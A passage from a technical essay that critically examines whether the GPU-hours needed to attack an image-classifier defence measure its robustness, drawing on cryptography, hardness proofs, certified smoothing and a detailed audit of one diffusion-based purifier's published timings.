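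Mislabelled images are an extreme case, because the rest of the training data pulls the model back towards the correct label. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long an attacker would need on real photographs. The method also doesn't check the attack the way the previous test does, because a successful change may not exist within the bound.

### When attack time does track robustness

Under controlled conditions, attack time can indicate how close an image is to a class boundary. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) used it to detect adversarial images. Most attacks stop soon after an image crosses into the wrong class, which leaves it close to the boundary, so a second attack should change its label again quickly. An ordinary image usually lies further from any boundary, so attacking it should take longer.

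The researchers checked whether attack time reflects robustness by comparing it with CLEVER, an independent measure that samples gradients around an image to estimate the smallest change that would alter the model's answer. They timed JSMA, an attack that repeatedly changes the most influential pixels, on 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 examples with CLEVER scores between 0 and 0.3. Examples with higher scores generally took longer to attack. Computing an untargeted CLEVER score took about 450 seconds per MNIST image and 1,150 per CIFAR-10 image on a GTX 1080, so attack time was attractive as a faster substitute.

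BIM, stopped at its first success, needed an average of 148 queries on ordinary MNIST images and 16 on adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 65 and 14. A detector based on these counts recognised 99.8% of adversarial images on MNIST and 93.0% on CIFAR-10, but it also wrongly rejected up to about 10% of ordinary images on MNIST and up to about 26% on CIFAR-10.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues pushed adversarial images further past the boundary by requiring the model to be more confident in its wrong answer. On MNIST, the average number of iterations needed to re-attack these images rose from 1 to 43, and the CLEVER score rose from about 0 to 0.17. This is good evidence that robustness affects attack effort, because the researchers changed robustness and the effort changed with it. The relationship wasn't proportional, though. Between two intermediate settings, the iterations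 rose from 20 to 31 while the CLEVER score stayed at 0.14.

How well attack time indicated robustness also depended on the attack. A one-step attack takes the same time on every image, so its time doesn't indicate robustness. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave unstable results because it keeps searching for smaller changes after its first success. Even for suitable attacks, Zhao and colleagues counted iterations instead of seconds because the computer's changing load made the times too variable.

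All these comparisons are between images attacked in the same way on the same model, so each gradient evaluation takes about the same time, and whatever hinders the attack on one image probably hinders it on the others. Neither condition holds when a purifier is compared with its static model, so a longer attack time doesn't necessarily mean that the purifier's images are further from a boundary. CLEVER wouldn't show whether they are, because it relies on gradients, which a purifier may mask. *Attack as Defense* therefore supports using attack time to rank inputs to one model, but not to rank defences.

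### How cryptographers use attack times

Cryptographers also estimate security from the best attack they know, and those estimates are upper limits. A well-documented case is SHA-1, a function that turns any file into a 160-bit fingerprint. It is secure only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with two given beginnings and extends both until their fingerprints match. Such a collision can let someone transfer a digital signature from one document to another.

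A generic search finds such a collision for any 160-bit function after about 2^80 computations. Attacks designed for SHA-1 reduced the estimate to 2^77.1 and then to 2^67.1. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Leurent and Peyrin lowered it to 2^63.4 and carried out the attack. They rented 900 GTX 1060 cards for two months, about 1.3 million GPU-hours, for $75,000. They estimate that the attack would cost $45,000 at the lower rental prices that followed and without the time they lost in preparation.

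| | SHA-1 chosen-prefix collision |
|---|---|
| Estimated time on GTX 1060 cards | 107 GPU-years |
| Estimated time on GTX 1080 Ti cards | 34 GPU-years |
| Time for a generic search on GTX 1060 cards, at the same rate | About 10 million GPU-years |

Better attacks had reduced the work of breaking SHA-1 by a factor of about 100,000, although SHA-1 itself had not changed. Anyone who had treated the generic search as a lower limit on that work would have been wrong by the same factor.

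Cryptographers count work in SHA-1 computations to compare attacks across machines, but the count can itself depend on the machine. One earlier collision attack counts as 2^61 computations on an ordinary processor and 2^64.7 on a GPU, 13 times as many. Presumably the GPU speeds up plain SHA-1 more than it speeds up the attack. Converting attack times with a reference model can go wrong in the same way.

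Cryptographers' estimates still deserve more trust than most attack times for image defences, because many people have tried to lower those estimates. After researchers published a theoretical collision attack on SHA-1, others improved on it for years. The US standards agency NIST deprecated the function in 2011 rather than wait for the attack to become affordable, and nobody computed an actual collision until six years later. For a new image defence, the published time often comes from its own designers after a few weeks of work, and outsiders may not have attacked it yet.

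Cryptographers also state what a scheme's security depends on. A proof may show that anyone who can forge a signature can also solve a particular mathematical problem. The scheme's security then depends on the assumption that the problem is hard, which people who have never seen the scheme can test. A GPU-hour figure for an image defence seldom comes with a stated assumption that others can test.

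### Could a hard problem protect a classifier?

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that finding an adversarial example for a ReLU network, a common type, is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient program can solve every case. Particular cases may still be easy, so the theorem does not provide the missing lower limit on attack time.

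This theorem concerns the worst case, so it could hold even if most networks, or every network anyone has trained, were easy to attack. Marro and Lombardi's own experiments suggest that ordinary attacks often do very well. They computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then ran seven standard attacks on the same images. On average, the closest adversarial example found by any of the seven was only 2.04% to 4.65% farther away than the nearest one. For small networks, exact calculations like these are another way to check whether an attack is missing adversarial examples.

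Training a network to be robust on even a single input is provably harder in the worst case than attacking it, assuming a standard conjecture that extends P ≠ NP. One proposed remedy is a defence that runs its own attack on each incoming image before accepting the classification. The attacker then has the harder problem, but the defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every image.

A useful defence would need a problem that is hard in typical cases but easy for the defender. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, build a classifier that uses digital signatures for this. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the private key, nobody should be able to sign a new message in any reasonable time. They start from an ordinary, breakable classifier h and change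 the task.

1. For each input x, generate a fresh pair of keys and use the private key to compute a short signature σ for x.
2. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, which lets a reader recover it even if some of its bits have changed.
3. Give the classifier x, σ and the encoded public key together as one input.
4. The classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns h(x). Otherwise it rejects the input.

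An attacker who changes x needs a valid signature for the new version. The error-correcting code stops the attacker from replacing the public key with one whose private key they know, because that would take more changes than they are allowed. They must therefore forge a signature. Garg and colleagues prove that an attacker with realistic computing power therefore succeeds barely more often than h errs on unaltered inputs. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and fool the new classifier at least as often as they could fool h.

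The adversarial examples still exist, so here the attacker's computing time is the protection. Checking a signature takes the classifier very little time, and longer keys add far more work for a forger than for the defender. If exhaustive search is the best way to forge a signature, one extra bit doubles the attacker's work. By contrast, making a purifier twice as slow doubles the work for both attacker and defender.

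The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because any efficient way to fool the classifier beyond its ordinary errors would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. A slow purifier has no such proof behind it. BPDA avoided PixelDefend's long backward pass without solving any hard problem, because attackers didn't need to compute those gradients.

The construction has a drawback for photographs, which don't come with signatures that can be used to verify every bit. If they did, a defender could check the signatures without any theory of robust classification. Garg and colleagues also count changed bits instead of limiting how far each colour value moves, and they let the classifier reject suspicious inputs. They give a second construction for classifiers that must always answer, but it works only for a specially designed task. They leave open whether a similar approach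 can protect image classifiers.

A converse has also been proved. If a classifier is much more robust against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones, and its inputs are easy to generate, then some problems in NP must be hard on average. Nobody has proved that such problems exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. A designer who claims this kind of robustness therefore relies on a hardness assumption, even if their paper doesn't state one.

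Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that at least one of two things exists for every classification task that is learnable with limited computing. One is an attack using about S operations that fools every defender using far fewer than √S. The other is a defence using about S operations that withstands every attacker using far fewer than √S. If S is a trillion, √S is a million, so such a defence is guaranteed to withstand only attackers with far less than a millionth of the defender's computing. People who cite GPU-hours as evidence of a defence's strength usually have in mind an attacker who uses more computing than the defender.

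The same paper has a more encouraging result for defences that do extra work on each input. On a specially constructed task with many valid answers, a defender who computes after seeing the attacker's input can withstand attacks that would defeat any fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and it does not show that purifying a photograph provides similar protection.

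### Guarantees that don't depend on the attacker's computing

Certified defences avoid the need to estimate T*. For some images, they prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance, however many GPU-hours the attacker uses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this by adding random noise to an image many times, classifying each noisy copy, and returning the most common answer.

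Suppose the underlying classifier gives the winning label with probability at least p, and the noise has standard deviation s. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If s is 0.25 and p is 0.99, R is about 0.58. A small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the formula limits how many votes that shift can alter. The proof makes no assumption about the network or about how the attacker searches.

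The defender has to estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, so the 10,000 test images would take about 42 GPU-hours. An ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Unlike an attack time, the guarantee these GPU-hours produce still holds if someone finds a better attack.

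The guarantee covers only small changes, however. On ImageNet, 49% of test images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. An ℓ2 change of that size could alter about 250 colour values by 8 out of 255 each. The usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows the same change to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, for a total ℓ2 size of 1.74. A certificate for a radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't cover most of the changes that bound allows.

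In everyday use, the defender would probably predict with far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The program may then decline to answer when the vote is close, and an attacker can sometimes force this with a change slightly smaller than R. The certificate guarantees that such a change won't alter the smoothed classifier's answer, but not that the program will return an answer.

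*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences as often impractical because they need so much computing. That objection is weakening. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its method calculates the effect of the smoothing noise using a locally linear approximation of the network.

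Jung and Szyller also attacked the images they had planted in two certified defences, one of which used randomised smoothing. They found no successful change inside any certified radius, as the theory predicts. But with smoothing, the average radius was only 0.061 for planted images, against 0.449 for ordinary ones. In the other defence, about 4.6% of the planted images they attacked had a radius of zero. For an image without a certificate, or for changes larger than its radius, an evaluator has to run attacks, and the time a successful attack takes is again only an upper limit on the time needed.

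## Checking a published claim step by step

In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2024) aimed to build a purifier that takes a long time to attack. Their 2025 revision gives attack times alongside accuracies for their own defence and for DiffPure, so a reader can recalculate most of their results. By their figures, making 100 adversarial images takes about 1,350 GPU-hours against their defence and 200 against DiffPure, though part of that gap probably comes from how they measured it.

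### How the defence works

Yeh and colleagues train a purifier to move an image in the opposite direction from an attack, past the original and further from the class boundary. They call this route an opposite adversarial path. They first tried this on CIFAR-10 images using the correct labels. Three steps along the path raised accuracy under attack from 0.18% to 83.64%, and ten steps raised it to 99.86%.

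A defence in use doesn't have the correct labels, so the researchers trained a network to predict the shifted image from an attacked one. They used DISCO, an earlier purifier that re-estimates each pixel's colour from the features around it. Training DISCO to aim one step past the original image raised accuracy from 73% to 86% against an attack computed on the classifier alone. Aiming seven steps past it lowered accuracy to 56%, so they chose one step.

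The full defence adds a diffusion model and purifies two versions of the image side by side.

1. Find which of ten stored pictures, one per class, has colours closest to those of the incoming image, and make a copy of the incoming image in those colours.
2. Add noise to the image and to the copy, then remove it from each in 100 denoising steps. On the image's own path, the trained network also pulls each step towards its prediction.
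3. Give the purified copy the colours of the purified image.
4. Repeat the first three steps on the result with half the diffusion time, which means 50 denoising steps on each path, and classify the final image.

The recoloured copy contains none of the attacker's pixel values. The idea of using it came from an idealised test in which a clean version of the attacked picture guided the purification. Accuracy in that test was 93.0% under attack and 93.5% without an attack. A deployed defence has no clean version, so it uses the recoloured copy as the guide instead.

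Yeh and colleagues argue that an attacker needs gradients through both paths and can save time only by taking fewer steps or averaging fewer random draws, either of which weakens the attack. They add that a designer can always include more paths. Their argument follows up Croce and colleagues' suggestion that a slow defence might impose even more computation on the attacker.

### The predicted attack-to-defence ratio

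Yeh and colleagues support the argument with a formula. Let T be the number of denoising steps and M the number of parameters in the diffusion model. One purification runs the model T times, so its cost grows as M · T. For the attack they assume the adjoint method, as DiffPure's designers did. They take its cost per step, which grows as log₂ T, from *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), and multiply it by M:

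attack / defence = (M · T · log₂ T) / (M · T) = log₂ T.

With 100 denoising steps and 20 random draws, the predicted ratio is 20 × 6.64, or about 133. They then timed the attack and the defence on four images in batches of two, using one V100 and five runs. The attack combined EOT with what they call BPDA, although their version computes gradients with the adjoint method instead of a simple stand-in.

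| Defence | Purification time (seconds) | Attack time (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 35.20 ± 0.67 | 2,509 ± 116 | 71 |
| Their defence with one path | 34.59 ± 0.95 | 2,504 ± 113 | 72 |
| Their defence with two paths | 72.84 ± 34.41 | 7,517 ± 1,970 | 103 |

The measured ratios are not far from 133, but the formula puts the logarithm in the wrong place. The adjoint method's backward pass needs the same random noise as the forward pass. To save memory, *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* rebuilds that noise by repeatedly halving the time interval, and the number of halvings grows as log₂ T. Each halving draws some random numbers without running the diffusion model, so M should not multiply the logarithm. For a large model, the logarithmic part adds little computation to each step.

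The size of that addition also depends on the software. *Efficient and Accurate Gradients for Neural SDEs* (2021) introduces a different routine for rebuilding the noise, which was substantially faster in every case tested. An attacker can also store the noise instead of rebuilding it. For one purification of a CIFAR-10 image, 100 steps of 3,072 values take up about 1.2 megabytes. The attack in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* stores the noise, so the logarithm disappears.

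Raising T from 50 to 200 could test the formula. The ratio should increase by 35% if Yeh and colleagues are right, and hardly at all if the logarithm applies only to the noise.

The formula also omits the number of attack steps, which may understate the attacker's work. One attack step with 20 draws needs 20 forward passes through the purifier and 20 backward passes. If each backward pass takes at least as long as a forward pass and the draws run one after another, a ratio of 71 leaves time for one step but not two. The timing test therefore covered either a single step or many draws processed in parallel. Yeh and colleagues don't give the number of steps, so a reader can't tell which.

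According to the paper's analysis, a second path doubles the work for both attacker and defender, which would leave the ratio unchanged. But the measured ratio rose from 72 to 103. The most likely reason is that the purification time varied so much between runs. If the ± is a standard deviation over the five runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean time runs from about 30 to 116 seconds.

Counting denoising steps gives a steadier estimate of purification time. Two paths of 100 steps and two of 50 make 300 steps, three times as many as in DiffPure. Three times DiffPure's purification time is 106 seconds, and dividing the attack time of 7,517 seconds by that gives 71, the same ratio as for DiffPure. The apparent advantage may be only noise in five measurements. Timing the two-path purifier a hundred times would take about two hours and would probably show whether the advantage is real.

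### GPU-hours per success

The paper's main comparison gives the attack time per image for three attacks on CIFAR-10, all at a bound of 8/255. The table reports each time divided by the share of images broken, measured as the drop in accuracy.

| Attack and defence | Seconds per image | Accuracy before and after | GPU-hours per success | GPU-hours for 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT, DiffPure | 593 | 92.38%, 80.92% | 1.4 | 144 |
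| BPDA with EOT, two paths | 6,881 | 92.08%, 81.25% | 17.6 | 1,765 |
| PGD with EOT, DiffPure | 3,633 | 96.88%, 46.88% | 2.0 | 202 |
| PGD with EOT, two paths | 22,722 | 100%, 53.12% | 13.5 | 1,346 |
| DiffAttack, DiffPure | Not given | 89.02%, 46.88% | Unknown | Unknown |
| DiffAttack, two paths | 20,397 | 95.31%, 93.75% | About 360 | About 36,000 |

PGD with EOT uses 6.7 times as much GPU time per success on the two-path defence as on DiffPure, nearly all because each attempt takes 6.3 times as long. The attack breaks 47% of images on the two-path defence and 50% on DiffPure, so the designers' case depends almost entirely on the attack being slower rather than on adversarial examples being rarer.

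These figures are GPU-hours only if each time is for one card. The paper says the card was a V100, but not how many were used for the times in the main comparison. It does say that testing a batch of 200 images on the two-path defence with BPDA and EOT took two days on eight V100s. At the published 6,881 seconds per image, 200 images take 382 hours on one card or 48 hours on eight, which matches the reported two days, so the published time must be for one card. The paper gives no similar detail for checking the PGD times. If those were elapsed times on eight cards, 100 successes on the two-path defence would take nearly 10,800 GPU-hours.

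### Why one slowdown is 3.0 and the other 11.6

In the main comparison, BPDA with EOT takes 11.6 times as long on the two-path defence as on DiffPure. In the separate timing test, the same kind of attack takes 3.0 times as long, exactly as expected from the number of denoising steps. The settings may differ between the two tests, since the timing test used four images in batches of two, while the main comparison used sets of 200, with no batch size or number of attack steps reported. But both defences should have had the same settings within each test, and a change that affects them equally can't raise the ratio from 3.0 to 11.6.

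Part of the answer may be a mistake in units. The timing test doesn't specify whether its times are totals for four images or averages per image.

| Attack time per image | DiffPure | Two paths |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 593 seconds | 6,881 seconds |
| Timing test, if its times are totals for four images | 627 seconds | 1,879 seconds |
| Timing test, if its times are per image | 2,509 seconds | 7,517 seconds |

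If they are totals, the two tests' results match for DiffPure but differ by a factor of 3.7 for the two-path defence. If they are averages, the results match for the two-path defence, and those for DiffPure differ by a factor of 4.2. Either way, someone may have divided only one of the two times in the main comparison by four.

The remark about eight V100s suggests that the DiffPure time is the wrong one. Yeh and colleagues say that the same test on DiffPure took less than a day. At 593 seconds per image it would have taken about four hours, and "less than a day" would be an unusual way to describe that. If the correct time is four times as long, or 2,372 seconds per image, the test took about 16 hours. A success on DiffPure then takes 5.7 GPU-hours instead of 1.4, and a success on the two-path defence takes about three times as many. Only the original logs could confirm this.

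The factor of 6.3 under PGD is also about twice what you would expect from the denoising steps. One possible cause is that holding two paths in memory leaves less room on the card for other images, and smaller batches can make the same computation several times slower. The extra time would then depend on the V100's memory and could shrink on a newer card. Another possible cause is that the two attacks ran for different numbers of steps.

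If the true factor is 3.0, GPU time per success rises by a factor of 3.2 under PGD. The defender's purification time would also roughly triple if it is proportional to the number of steps, although the measured time only doubled. On the published figures, the defender uses more compute than the attacker unless at least one successful adversarial image arrives for every 670 to 2,700 ordinary ones, depending on how one interprets the timing test.

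### Too few images

The paper doesn't state how many images the PGD attack used, but all four of its percentages match multiples of 1/32 after rounding. With 32 images, the attack would have reduced the number classified correctly from 31 to 15 for DiffPure and from 32 to 17 for the two-path defence. The sample could also have been 64 images, with each count doubled.

A score of 100% before the attack is suspiciously high. The unprotected classifier labels only 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, and the two-path defence scored 92.08% in the larger BPDA test. A defence with 92% accuracy would label all 32 images in a random sample correctly about 7% of the time, and all 64 in a larger one about 0.5% of the time. The sample was therefore probably 32 images rather than 64, unless someone hand-picked them.

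The difference in robust accuracy between 53.12% and 46.88% means little because it amounts to two images out of 32. When the MEFA researchers ran the same attack on DiffPure three times, using the same 60 images and purifying each result once, they measured robust accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%, which is a wider spread than the gap between the two defences. If the time per success rests on 15 successes, chance alone makes it uncertain by about 19%, which isn't enough to explain a factor of 6.7. The 1,346 GPU-hours are an extrapolation, because nobody has produced 100 adversarial images in this test.

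The DiffAttack result is far weaker. Its percentages match 61 correct images out of 64 before the attack and 60 after it. The estimate of 36,000 GPU-hours for 100 successes, about four years on one GPU, therefore depends on a single image, which the random purifier might have misclassified even without the attack.

### An attack on one path

*DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss to counter vanishing gradients. The loss compares the noisy image at each stage with the corresponding image during denoising. The attack pushes the two apart, which gives it a signal from many points along the purification, but it assumes a single chain of images.

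Yeh and colleagues attribute their high accuracy of 93.75% to DiffAttack computing gradients on one path and ignoring the other. They present this as a merit of the defence, but an attacker who knows about the second path would include it, most obviously by summing the same loss over both paths and both rounds of purification. Until someone tries that, 20,397 seconds per image is only the running time of an attack designed for a different defence.

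Elsewhere they say that every adaptive attack must target both paths, and that their defence therefore faces attacks twice as strong. Computing two gradients takes more computation, but the resulting attack may be no better at fooling the classifier.

The comparison with DiffPure doesn't help, because its row lists no time. The row's accuracies, 89.02% and 46.88%, match those published in *DiffAttack*, so Yeh and colleagues appear to have copied them. MEFA's recheck gave a much higher robust accuracy.

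### Attacks that could be faster

Yeh and colleagues did look for better gradients. DiffPure's code runs the whole denoising process in one call and computes its gradient in another. They split the process into 100 calls and computed a gradient for each, which probably gives numerical errors less distance to build up over. On 64 CIFAR-10 images, this reduced DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack from 76.56% to 64.06%. Accuracy fell from 26.56% to 20.31% on CIFAR-100 and from 46.88% to 28.13% on ImageNet.

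They used this finer method for their adaptive attacks, which makes the evaluation more careful than DiffPure's own. But the gradients are still approximate, and they acknowledge in the paper's conclusion that the defence's performance "may be overestimated" for that reason. Full gradients with checkpointing would remove the approximation. In MEFA's tests, BPDA with EOT left DiffPure with 86.08% accuracy, about twice what remained under full gradients.

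Another reason for doubt is that DISCO, the trained part of the defence, had an accuracy of 47.18% under BPDA but zero when Lee and Kim computed gradients through all of it. Yeh and colleagues trained their version towards a different target, and the diffusion model may protect it, but they report no full-gradient attack on it.

An attacker who wants 100 images quickly would probably start with a surrogate. Lee and Kim's surrogate used a fifth of DiffPure's denoising steps, and their attack left DiffPure with almost the same accuracy as Yeh and colleagues measured using all the steps. Reducing the two-path defence from 300 steps to 60 might cut an attempt from 22,722 seconds to about 4,500. The surrogate attack would then need less GPU time per success than the original if it broke more than 9.4% of the images. If it broke as many as the original, 100 successes would take about 270 GPU-hours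 instead of 1,346.

When computing gradients, the attacker could also leave out the second round of purification, or replace the recolouring and its later reversal with a function that changes nothing. The attacker would then run the complete defence only to check the finished images. These shortcuts might fail, but the designers don't consider them when they argue that an attacker can save time only by using fewer steps or fewer draws.

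No one appears to have published a later attack on this defence. This is only weak evidence that the defence is strong, because few researchers take the time to attack a single slow defence.

### What to record

A fuller record would have made most of these problems easy to resolve. The checklist below lists the items that mattered in this case.

| What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Model and number of GPUs, and whether times are elapsed time or GPU time | A time per image with no number of cards |
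| Number of images, how they were chosen, and the number broken | Accuracy before the attack is higher than the unprotected classifier's |
| Attack steps, random draws and batch size for each defence | The slowdown differs from the ratio of denoising steps |
| Time for one defended prediction, with its variation over many runs | The variation is as large as the claimed improvement |
| How the attack computes gradients | A finer calculation breaks many more images |
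| Which parts of the defence the attack includes | Accuracy hardly falls under an attack made for another defence |
| Results with more steps and a wider bound | More steps keep breaking images, or accuracy stays high under a very wide bound |
| Times for other attacks, including a surrogate | The only timed attack is also the slowest available |
| Where each comparison figure comes from | A copied accuracy has no matching time |

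Evaluators can check gradients on a purifier short enough for an ordinary backward pass. The MEFA researchers confirmed that their memory-saving gradients matched exact ones to within about one part in a million. Evaluators can also widen the perturbation bound until adversarial examples must exist, then test whether the attack finds them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* raised the bound from 8/255 to 128/255, wide enough to turn any image grey, and the accuracies of two purifiers fell to 30% and 35% on ten web pages. To tell whether the attack missed any adversarial examples, evaluators would need to compare those accuracies with the accuracy of guessing.

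The attack program should save every finished image, including those that failed to fool the defence. A separate script can then count the successes:

1. Load the original images, their correct labels and the saved attack images.
2. Check that no colour value has moved by more than 8/255 from the original image, and that all values are still in the valid range.
3. Run the complete defence on each original and each attacked image, with every path, round and denoising step.
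4. Repeat this with at least 50 fresh random draws and average the class scores.
5. Count a success if the average is right for the original image and wrong for the attacked one.
6. Divide the total GPU-hours of the attack, failed attempts included, by the number of successes.

The script should share no code with the attack except the defence itself, so a mistake in the attack's bound or stopping rule can't affect the count. The repeated draws keep chance successes out of the count and make it more stable. With 50 purifications per image instead of one, MEFA's three trials on the same 60 images gave 55%, 57% and 58%.

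For the two-path defence, purifying 32 attacked images 50 times each would take between 8 and 32 GPU-hours, depending on how one interprets the timing test. Purifying the 32 original images would take the same amount again. The PGD attack on those 32 images took about 202 GPU-hours.
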